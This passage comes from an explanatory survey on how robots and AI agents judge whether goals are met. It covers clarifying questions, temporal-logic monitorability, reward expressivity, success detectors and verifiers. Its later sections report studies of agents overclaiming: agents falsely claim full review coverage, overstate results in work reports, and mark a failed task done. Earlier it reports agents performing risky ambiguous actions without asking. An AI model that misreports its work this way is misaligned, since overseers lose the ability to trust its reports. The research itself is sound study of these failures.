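*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that a robot unsure which utility function a person has still assumes they have one. If some values cannot be traded off against each other, the person has no such function for the robot to estimate.

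### When a question is worth the interruption

The robot can also ask people what they want done with their dishes. An answer is also behaviour, so the formal result still applies, but learning from answers requires only the mild assumption that people usually know what they want and say so.

Suppose a householder tells a robot to "clear the dishes". The householder may want everything in the dishwasher, or the plates stacked by the sink because they are hand-painted and need washing by hand. The robot assigns a 90% probability to the first reading. The losses below are invented.

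| Robot's choice | Loss if the person wants the dishwasher | Loss if the person wants stacking | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the dishwasher | 0 | 40 | 4 |
| Stack by the sink | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Ask, then do as told | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice has an average loss of 4. A reliable answer removes that loss, so asking is worthwhile if the loss from the interruption is less than 4, and here it is 1. The robot should load the dishwasher without asking only if it is more than 97.5% sure of the first reading, and should stack without asking only if it is less than about 17% sure of that reading.

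The answer need not be perfect. If it is right 90% of the time and the robot combines it with its prior beliefs, the expected loss after asking is about 0.9, or 1.9 including the interruption. That is still well below the expected loss of 4 from guessing. The stakes matter more than the answer's accuracy. If the plates were ordinary and a mistaken wash meant a loss of 4 instead of 40, the expected loss from guessing would be only 0.4, and the robot should not ask.

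Overconfidence keeps a robot from asking questions in the same way. If it is 99% sure when it should be 90% sure, it expects to lose only 0.4 by guessing, so it guesses instead of asking and loses 4 on average.

### How often language models ask

Most language-model agents rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On its information-seeking tasks, where users most often left requirements unsaid, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents instructions with missing or ambiguous information. The rate of asking was 26.6% in one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the others.

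Agents also seem to ignore the stakes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 2,208 versions of instructions for 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code. The versions varied in how clearly they identified the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared or production systems. In the dishes example, a tenfold change in the harm from a mistake was enough to reverse the decision.

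Ambiguity about the target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with a fully named target to 8.6% with the vaguest description. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents asked the user in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs. Some instructions were complete, so the ideal rate is well below 100%. One model asked three times as often in its maker's own harness as in another. Ji and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a built-in tool for asking the user. Most of the models they tested were small.

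When agents do ask, the gains can be large. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs and told agents to question a simulated client before writing any code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. Asking therefore recovered about three-fifths of the performance lost to missing information. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) found a similar gap in planning tasks. Even the strongest model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan for 58% of tasks when it had to obtain the facts by asking.

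A question can also fail because the user gives an unhelpful answer. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, partly because the answers filled the model's input with irrelevant material.

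Training may partly explain why models don't ask more questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually rewards a single highly rated reply, which discourages a model from replying with a question. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trained a model on a different score, which combines the share of its questions that were useful with the share of gaps it found. An agent that finds both gaps in a task by asking ten questions, eight of them useless, scores only 0.33 out of 1. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it was still wrong about whether to ask roughly one time in six.

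## Which goals can be judged from a finite record

Even if the householder's answers established exactly what the robot should bring about, and perfect sensors removed any uncertainty about the present state, some goals would still be impossible to judge. These goals concern an unlimited future, and the robot only ever has a finite record.

### Three goals in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a notation for goals about what happens over time. Computer scientists first used it to specify how programs should behave. An LTL formula describes a *run*, an endless sequence of states, using ordinary logic and a few extra operators. F means "at some time", G means "at every time", U means "until" and ¬ means "not".

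| Goal for the robot | Formula | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At some time the kitchen is clean | F clean | Yes | No |
| No dish ever breaks | G ¬broken | No | Yes |
| The kitchen becomes clean again and again forever | GF clean | No | No |

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a three-valued verdict that Bauer and colleagues introduced for monitoring programs as they run. Given the record so far, the verdict is *true* if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, *false* if no continuation does, and *undetermined* otherwise. A record that yields true or false is called a *definitive prefix*, and nothing that happens afterwards can change its verdict.

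The verdict on the first goal is "true" as soon as the kitchen is clean. It can never be "false", because even after a thousand dirty days the kitchen might be clean on the next one. The verdict on the second goal is "false" as soon as a dish breaks, but it can never be "true", because a dish might break even after a thousand days without breakage. The verdict on the third goal is always undetermined, because after any finite record the kitchen could be clean every day, which would satisfy the formula, or never clean again, which would violate it.

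A monitoring program can reach the same results by rewriting the formula after each observation, so that it always describes what the rest of the run must satisfy. If the formula is F clean, observing a dirty kitchen leaves it unchanged, and observing a clean one turns it into "true". GF clean stays the same whatever the monitor observes, so even a year of observation brings the monitor no closer to a verdict.

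Goals of the third kind are common in practice. Amjad and colleagues give the standard example of a system that must eventually acknowledge every request. Similarly, if a householder wants a robot to bring a clean plate whenever someone asks but doesn't say how soon, no finite record can settle whether the robot has met the goal. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports an automatic check of 97 LTL formulas from a standard collection of specification patterns. For 42 of them, some finite record rules out ever reaching a verdict. Of the other 55, a finite record could only refute 40, could only confirm 6, and could either refute or confirm 9.

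Small changes of wording can move a goal from one group to another. A record can refute the goal "The kitchen is clean at some time and no dish ever breaks" but can never confirm it, because of the word "ever". The householder may have meant only that the kitchen should become clean and that no dish should break before then, written ¬broken U clean. A record can confirm or refute this second goal, although the goal stays undetermined while the kitchen is dirty and the dishes are whole.

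Researchers disagree about whether to call the first version "monitorable". *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) traces such disagreements to the different guarantees that people expect from a monitor. If a monitor only has to avoid wrong verdicts, every goal is monitorable, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong. Requiring it to also catch every violation, or every success, rules out many goals.

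A designer who needs some answer can have the monitor return a guess. In another scheme by Bauer and colleagues, the monitor replaces "undetermined" with "presumably true" or "presumably false" by judging the record as if the run had ended there. If no dish has broken so far, the dishes are presumably safe. For GF clean, the guess depends only on the latest state, so it flips each time somebody dirties a plate. These guesses are not guaranteed to be right.

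### Why samples may not be enough to learn a goal

A robot in training has to judge a policy by estimating how likely that policy is to meet the goal across all the runs it could produce. This is harder than judging whether one run meets the goal, even for a goal as simple as F clean.

The usual standard is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, learning. The designer picks a tolerance, say 0.05, and an acceptable chance of failure, say 10%. The algorithm must then have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy whose probability of meeting the goal is within 0.05 of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may depend on those two figures and on the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

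*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it has a finite horizon, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps that is enough to determine whether any run satisfies the formula. None of the robot's three goals has a finite horizon, so none is learnable in this sense.

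Their proof uses pairs of environments that samples may fail to distinguish. In a kitchen version of the simplest pair, a dishwasher has two unlabelled buttons. One starts the wash and the other jams the machine permanently, but each press has only a small probability p of working. The left button starts the wash in the first kitchen, and the right button does in the second. The goal is for the wash to start eventually. The robot can practise and reset the machine any number of times.

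Until a press has an effect, both kitchens produce identical records, and the robot can only guess which one it is in. The chance that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and half of all guesses are wrong. To keep the chance of error below δ, the robot therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The designer cannot choose a number of presses that is large enough for every value of p.

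A wrong guess is also as bad as it could be. With unlimited time, repeatedly pressing the correct button is certain to start the wash, however small p is, while repeatedly pressing the other button eventually jams the machine. The robot therefore cannot ignore p just because it is tiny. The same problem arises in the same two kitchens when the goal is never to jam the machine.

Yang and colleagues show how to build a similar pair for any formula without a finite horizon. Such a formula always has some run whose verdict a later change could overturn, no matter how long the run has gone on. The rare event in the pair triggers that change. They also tested existing learning algorithms on the simplest pair. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply.

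The theorem covers algorithms that must work in every environment, so a designer who knows more about the environment can avoid its limit. If the designer knows that p is at least 0.01, 161 presses are enough to distinguish these two kitchens. Another option is an algorithm that reports a guaranteed bound on how far its policy is from optimal. In the worst case it reports a possible error of 1, which gives the designer no information.

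### What deadlines and discounts do to a goal

The other way to avoid the theorem's limit is to change the goal. Suppose the wash must start within 60 presses. The correct button now succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰. If p is 0.0001, that is only 0.6%, so although the button's effect is still hard to observe, picking the wrong button barely lowers the robot's chance of success. With a tolerance of 0.05, the choice matters only if p is above about 0.00085, and about 1,900 practice presses are enough to keep the chance of a serious error below 10%.

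A discount works in a similar way. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, found a general condition that covers both. An objective is learnable if, for every tolerance, some fixed number of opening steps always determines its value to within that tolerance. The condition is not necessary, since they also constructed a learnable objective that fails it.

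In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a version of the logic in which formulas have values between 0 and 1. With a discount factor λ, "at some time clean" is worth λⁿ if the kitchen is first clean at step n. "No dish ever breaks" is worth 1 − λᵐ if the first dish breaks at step m, and 1 if none does. A goal that joins two requirements with "and" has the smaller of their two values.

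If λ is 0.99, nothing that happens after step 459 can change the value of such a formula by more than 0.01, so the robot can judge it from a finite record. But the formula also ranks behaviour differently, as an example with two invented robots shows.

| | Kitchen first clean | First dish breaks | Value of "clean" | Value of "no breakage" | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty robot | Step 10 | Step 300 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
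| Careful robot | Step 60 | Never | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |

Only the careful robot meets the original goal, but the discounted goal ranks the hasty one higher, because discounting changes "never break a dish" to "don't break one soon". Moving λ closer to 1 brings the discounted goal closer to the original, but it also lengthens the record the robot needs, from 459 steps to 4,603 when λ is 0.999.

A deadline distorts the third goal the most. As Alur and colleagues point out, if the logic treats the run as ending at a fixed time, "clean again and again" and "clean from some time onwards", which are different goals in the original logic, both mean only that the kitchen is clean at the last step. A robot could satisfy both by leaving the kitchen filthy all year and cleaning it on the last evening. "Clean at least once a day for a year" keeps more of the intended meaning, and after a year the record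 shows whether the robot met it. If the designer drops "for a year", one dirty day can still refute the goal, but no finite record can confirm it. The designer has to choose both the interval and the duration, since neither can be derived from the original formula.

A deadline also helps only if the run reaches it. Amjad and colleagues assume that the run continues forever, while Aceto and colleagues also consider systems that may stop at any moment. Suppose the kitchen must be clean within 60 steps, and someone switches the robot off at step 30 while the kitchen is still dirty. The robot has failed, but a monitor that announced this at step 30 would have risked an error, because the robot might have continued and finished at step 40. Aceto and colleagues proved that when runs can stop like this, no monitor with irrevocable verdicts can be both error-free and complete, except for goals that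 every run meets or no run meets.

### What a reward function can express

A designer who has settled on a goal that the robot can judge may still be unable to write it as a reward. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea for the usual kind of reward function, a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step. They treated a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some Markov reward gives all of them a higher value than every other policy. They also considered tasks that rank policies or sequences of steps. They proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express.

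Their simplest instructive example has two states and two actions. In a kitchen version, a robot wipes the counter and the table in turn, choosing a red or a blue cloth each time. To avoid spreading germs, the householder accepts any fixed routine that uses a different cloth on each surface. The robot's state records which surface is in front of it but not which cloth it used last.

The value of a routine is the sum of two parts, one for the cloth it uses on the counter and one for the cloth it uses on the table. Write these as C and T. Then

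[C(red) + T(blue)] + [C(blue) + T(red)] = [C(red) + T(red)] + [C(blue) + T(blue)].

The two acceptable routines are on the left and the two unacceptable ones on the right. Because the totals are equal, no choice of rewards can make both acceptable routines score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the state also records the last cloth, the designer can solve this problem by rewarding each change of cloth.

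Such failures occur even when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also gave an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists, but the designer must know the environment, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two kitchens but no single reward that works in both.

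Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including lotteries in which chance decides which history occurs. Their theorem requires five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
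- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor may depend on the step but not on the futures.

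A goal satisfies all five if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step t such that the utility u of that step followed by history h is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

The cloth example violates the fifth axiom, which allows an earlier step to weaken or erase a preference between two futures but not to reverse it. The householder prefers blue on the table after using red on the counter, but prefers red on the table after using blue. With only the first four axioms, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the entire history, so a robot with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

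Bowling and colleagues do not show that every sensible goal obeys the axioms. Abel and Ho treat the axioms as one set of choices about what a goal means, and expect that others are possible. Someone who thinks two values cannot be compared rejects completeness. Limits on average harm can violate independence. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, a householder wants as many dishes washed as possible, with no more than one breakage a week on average.

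| Plan | Dishes washed | Average breakages | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 80 | 2 | No |
| C | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 35 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 50 | 1 | Yes |

The householder prefers A to B because B breaks more dishes than the limit allows. Mixing each plan equally with C reverses the preference, because both mixtures stay within the limit and the one with B washes more dishes. No reward function whose average the robot maximizes can reproduce this ranking. The designer could subtract a fixed amount for each breakage, but the robot could then trade any number of extra breakages for enough extra clean dishes.

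Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between finite histories, but no finite history settles whether a run meets the goal of having the kitchen become clean again and again forever. A designer might give the robot a reward of 1 each time it cleans the kitchen. Under that reward, a robot that cleans every hour ranks above one that cleans every day, although both meet the original goal equally well.

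## Estimating whether a goal is met from partial evidence

A goal with a deadline, such as "every dirty dish is dealt with by eight o'clock", is either met or not met at the deadline. A robot may still be unable to determine which, because its camera shows the counter but not the cupboards. It then has to estimate the probability that it has met the goal.

### Adding up the states in which the goal holds

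For a robot that keeps a belief state, this probability is a sum:

P(goal met | evidence) = Σ b(s), over every state s in which the goal holds

Here b(s) is the probability that the robot assigns to state s given the evidence. Suppose the householder is content if the dishes are in the dishwasher or washed by hand. The robot considers four possible states and then receives a picture of a bare counter. The numbers are invented.

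| State of the dishes | Probability before the picture | Chance of such a picture in this state | Probability after the picture | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dishwasher | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Washed by hand and put away | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Dirty, in the cupboard | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.19 | No |
| Dirty, on the counter | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 | No |

For each state, the robot multiplies the state's probability before the picture by the chance of such a picture in that state, then divides by the sum of these products over all states, 0.7375. The two states that meet the goal now have a total probability of 0.77, up from 0.60 before the picture.

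More pictures of the counter would hardly help. They can rule out dishes on the counter, but a bare counter is equally likely in the other three states. Even if the robot became certain that the counter was bare, its estimate would rise only to 80% (0.60 / 0.75). A load sensor in the dishwasher would help much more. If it reads "full" 90% of the time when the dishes are inside and 10% of the time otherwise, a reading of "full" raises the estimate from 77% to 96%.

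The result also depends on which states the robot considers. If it left out the cupboard row, the picture alone would bring its estimate to 96%. Its arithmetic would be correct, and the estimate would look the same as one backed by the load sensor.

The probability that a goal with several parts is met usually can't be worked out from the probability of each part alone. If the robot is 77% sure that the dishes are done and 90% sure that nothing broke, the probability of both could be anywhere from 67% to 77%, depending on how often the two kinds of failure happen together. Multiplying the figures gives 69%, which is right only if they are independent. Adding up the probabilities of the states in which both parts hold avoids this problem.

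A real kitchen has too many states to list, so Murphy's satisfaction model would learn to directly output the probability that the goal is met. Many current systems use a large pretrained model to estimate whether an attempt succeeded.

### Judging robots from video

To find out how often such answers are right, Navasardyan and colleagues collected 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. They gave 13 detectors the instruction and recording for each attempt and asked whether the attempt had succeeded. They scored each detector by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it recognizes. A detector that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 0.50.

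The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, though it dates from 2025 and newer models may do better. Detectors did well when they could judge the outcome by which object had moved, but did little better than chance when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. The visible difference in such cases may be only a few dozen pixels. No detector scored above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly.

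Balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on failures and on successes, can reveal weaknesses that plain accuracy hides when a test set is mostly one or the other. RoboFAC-7B is a specialized detector whose developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which almost 80% of the attempts were failures. Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source. It labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

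Two other recordings illustrate the bias towards success. In one, the robot drops an apple before reaching a bowl, and the bowl stays empty. Gemma-4-31B, the second-best detector, described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In the other, grapes appear to be in the robot's grip from one camera, but two other cameras show them on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success". Its reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. The errors did not come from reasoning too briefly, though harder cases may prompt longer reasoning.

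Gemini's average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797 when a model first selected the part of the image needed to judge the outcome and the detector received only that part. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The score on the assembly recordings was still only 0.59.

Specialized training has had mixed results. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot episodes and found none that did well across all tasks. Two of the 22 were models they had trained themselves, which ranked first and fourth. Because robot datasets contain mostly successes, they created examples of failure by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting it short.

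When Navasardyan and colleagues tested the larger detector on their own collection, it averaged 0.62, while the general-purpose model it started from averaged 0.68. The two tests differ because Lee and colleagues ask for a progress score from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no. But all five specialized detectors in the comparison scored below their starting models, two of them only marginally. Navasardyan and colleagues note that manufactured failures can leave traces, so a detector may learn to recognize how someone made the failure.

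These errors affect how well a robot learns from the verdicts. Lee and colleagues trained robots in simulations of three tasks, using reward models of varying accuracy. The more accurate the reward model, the better the robot became at the task, with a correlation of 0.83.

A designer can also accept the detector's limits and require more confidence before counting an attempt as a success. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLAW* while training a robot partly on imagined attempts. A video model predicts what the cameras would show, a vision-language model judges whether each imagined attempt succeeded, and the robot learns only from those that pass. On 40 attempts that people had labelled, the vision-language model's plain yes-or-no answers passed 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes, so only 15 of its 23 passes (65%) were correct.

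Guo and colleagues then counted an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false passes. A higher threshold usually rejects more true successes too. That matters little here because the video model can easily generate hundreds more attempts, whereas a false pass trains the robot on a movement that failed. After two rounds of training, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of trials, compared with 75.2% for one that had learned only from successful real attempts.

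A threshold works only if the judge tends to give failures lower probabilities than successes, so it cannot distinguish washed plates from hidden ones when both produce the same picture.

The judge also cannot catch errors in the video model. When the video model was trained only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that failed in reality. Even a perfect judge would have passed those videos, because they showed successes. After training on the robot's own attempts, including its failures, the video model made this mistake in only 1 of 20 cases.

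### Agents that check their own work

A software agent can gather evidence more easily than a robot with a fixed camera, since it can open files, run programs and write tests. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how well ten models use this advantage on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

An agent's final result does not show how well the agent judged its own work. If the result is wrong, the agent may have missed the error, or found it and failed to fix it. Luo and colleagues therefore examined the first complete solution in each run. Three language models read the run's record and marked when that solution appeared, whether the agent then checked it, and whether the check exposed an error. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the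 benchmark's official test, so they could compare the agent's verdict with the test result.

The replays worked in 98% of cases. The marking was less certain. On 20 runs, each of the three models matched human-corrected labels 77% to 87% of the time.

One task was to complete a proof that the order of addition does not matter. An agent wrote a full proof and ran the proof checker, which rejected one step. The agent corrected the step, ran the checker again and stopped. This case was easy to judge because the task was to produce a proof that the checker would accept.

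Across the ten models, agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct. Agents repaired about half of the errors they detected. Work after the first complete solution still raised average accuracy from 31.93% to 57.34% by the end of the run.

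It may seem odd that a check can catch most errors, rarely reject a right solution, and still be little better than a coin toss when it passes something. The explanation is that most of the first solutions were wrong. Let π be the share of solutions that are right, t the share of right solutions that pass and f the share of wrong solutions that pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(right | pass) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

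The agents' checks passed about 90% of correct solutions and about 39% of wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 solutions from agents of different ability.

| Share of solutions that are right | Right solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 351 | 20% |
| 31% | 279 | 269 | 51% |
| 80% | 720 | 78 | 90% |

The middle row is close to the study's average. In the last row, a solution that passes is far more likely to be right, although the check is no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

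The inputs are averages across ten models, and real models differ in their checks as well as their solutions. These are the figures for three of them:

| Model | First solutions that are right | Wrong solutions detected | Right solutions passed | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 93% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 92% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 90% | 67% |

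The small Qwen model caught a larger share of its errors than the two stronger models did, but its passes were much less reliable because it made many more errors. Perhaps stronger models avoid the mistakes that are easy to spot, so the ones they do make are harder to find.

An agent that misunderstands a task may check its work against the same misunderstanding. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in several harnesses. Many of the remaining failures came at the very end, when an agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. Agents that checked their work against criteria they had devised themselves often missed real errors.

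Sometimes a check produced no evidence. One harness set no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never finished.

Models can learn to use checks better. Luo and colleagues let a weaker model write a solution and had a stronger one check and repair it. They trained the weaker model on the stronger one's part of the successful runs. This raised the final accuracy of three models by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. Training on runs the stronger model completed alone helped less, perhaps because those runs did not show how to deal with the weaker model's mistakes. Some of the gain came from better first solutions, so the figures do not measure improvement in checking alone.

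### When the report departs from the record

People who delegate a task usually see the agent's final report but not the checks the agent ran. The report can be wrong even when the agent had all the evidence it needed.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that required little estimation. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files were short enough to fit together in the model's input, and the agent's record showed which ones it had opened. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line that appeared nowhere else.

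Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Most of the misleading reviews falsely claimed full coverage, and the others did not mention the gap.

The false claims hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely reported a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file. Runs that reported a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that some files still needed checking.

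In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents. Agents then more often covered every file, but their reports were no more honest. Depending on the model, agents did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates do not apply to agent work in general. They suggest that training may reward reports that merely look complete.

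Reports from ordinary work contain similar errors. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support.

They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent reported "Done" after merging some changes and passing 225 tests, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository.

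Some of the errors are misreports. One agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 after it added four, although the directory listing in its own records showed ten. Other errors are misjudgements, in which the agent draws the wrong conclusion from a real result. One agent announced that its fix was running in production and healthy because a health check had passed, but the check had run on an older version of the program.

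A success claim can be uninformative even if it is usually true. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared the claims of a strong and a weak agent on the same 361 computer tasks.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80.3% | 32.1% |
| Success claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |

The strong agent's claim of success adds almost nothing to the knowledge that it solves about 80% of such tasks, because it claimed success after 267 of the 290 tasks it solved (92%) and after 64 of the 71 it failed (90%). The weak agent's claim is more informative, raising the chance of success from 32% to 45%, even though it is wrong more often than right and so looks much less trustworthy.

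The strong agent mentioned no obstacle in 61 of its 64 false claims, and in about 9,100 calls it never used its explicit option to declare failure. But its reasoning often contained signs of trouble. Phrases such as "going in circles" or "not working" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Part of this difference is due to length, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then marked it as done.

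### Choosing an outside check

A second check is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. For the agents whose solutions are right 31% of the time, the first check passes 90% of right solutions and 39% of wrong ones. If a second check has the same pass rates and errs independently, a solution that passes both has a 71% chance of being right. If the two checks always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 51%, the same as with one check.

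Using a different model for the second check does not guarantee independence. A majority vote of Navasardyan and colleagues' three best robot detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. The choice of evidence also matters. Kumar and colleagues found that a language model judging from a single screenshot was ineffective on their tasks.

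*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web tasks designed around this choice. The judge, called the Universal Verifier, receives the user's request, the agent's actions and all the screenshots.

The verifier begins by writing a list of criteria from the request alone. When a single model call both wrote and scored the criteria, it tended to tailor them to what the agent had done. Models also added requirements the user had never stated, which led to unfair penalties. Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. For example, if the user asks the agent to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are unavailable, the verifier drops the criterion for ordinary blueberries once it finds that the shop has organic ones.

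The Universal Verifier then rates every screenshot's relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each. Some earlier judges used only the last few screenshots and could miss an important change in the middle of a long run. Others put dozens into one model call, which made the relevant detail hard to find. The Universal Verifier also scores the criteria twice, with and without the screenshots. If the agent reports that it booked a table but no screenshot supports this, the two scores should differ.

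A separate pass checks for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty added to the shopping basket. The initial criteria could not cover these because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong.

The verifier gives a *process score* and an *outcome*. The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points available on the criteria that applied. The outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for can get a full process score even though the outcome is "no". Using that score to decide whether the task was done would wrongly count it as done, while rating the agent on the outcome would penalize it for something it could not control.

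Rosset and colleagues report false-pass rates of 1% to 8% for their verifier, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager, two older judges. The verifier agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Better criteria alone accounted for roughly half of the improvement in agreement. Because people's verdicts are the standard, the test cannot reveal mistakes that the verifier and people both make.

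The verdict still involves a guess about what the user wanted. If a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table through one site and the agent uses another, a verdict of success depends on the assumption that the user mainly wanted the table. A user with a voucher for the first site would disagree, but no screenshot would show the voucher.

An outside check can also compare an agent's report with its records. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each with what the agent did. It looks for the kinds of error they had found in earlier reports, such as crediting a result to the wrong version of a program. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.71% when they gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged,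 90.93% were unfaithful, compared with 78.75% for the simple request.

This stricter reading produced some false alarms. In one case, an agent reported that installing a package had created a file, which the installation normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file existed, but the people who labelled the report accepted it.

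## Deciding when the evidence is enough to stop

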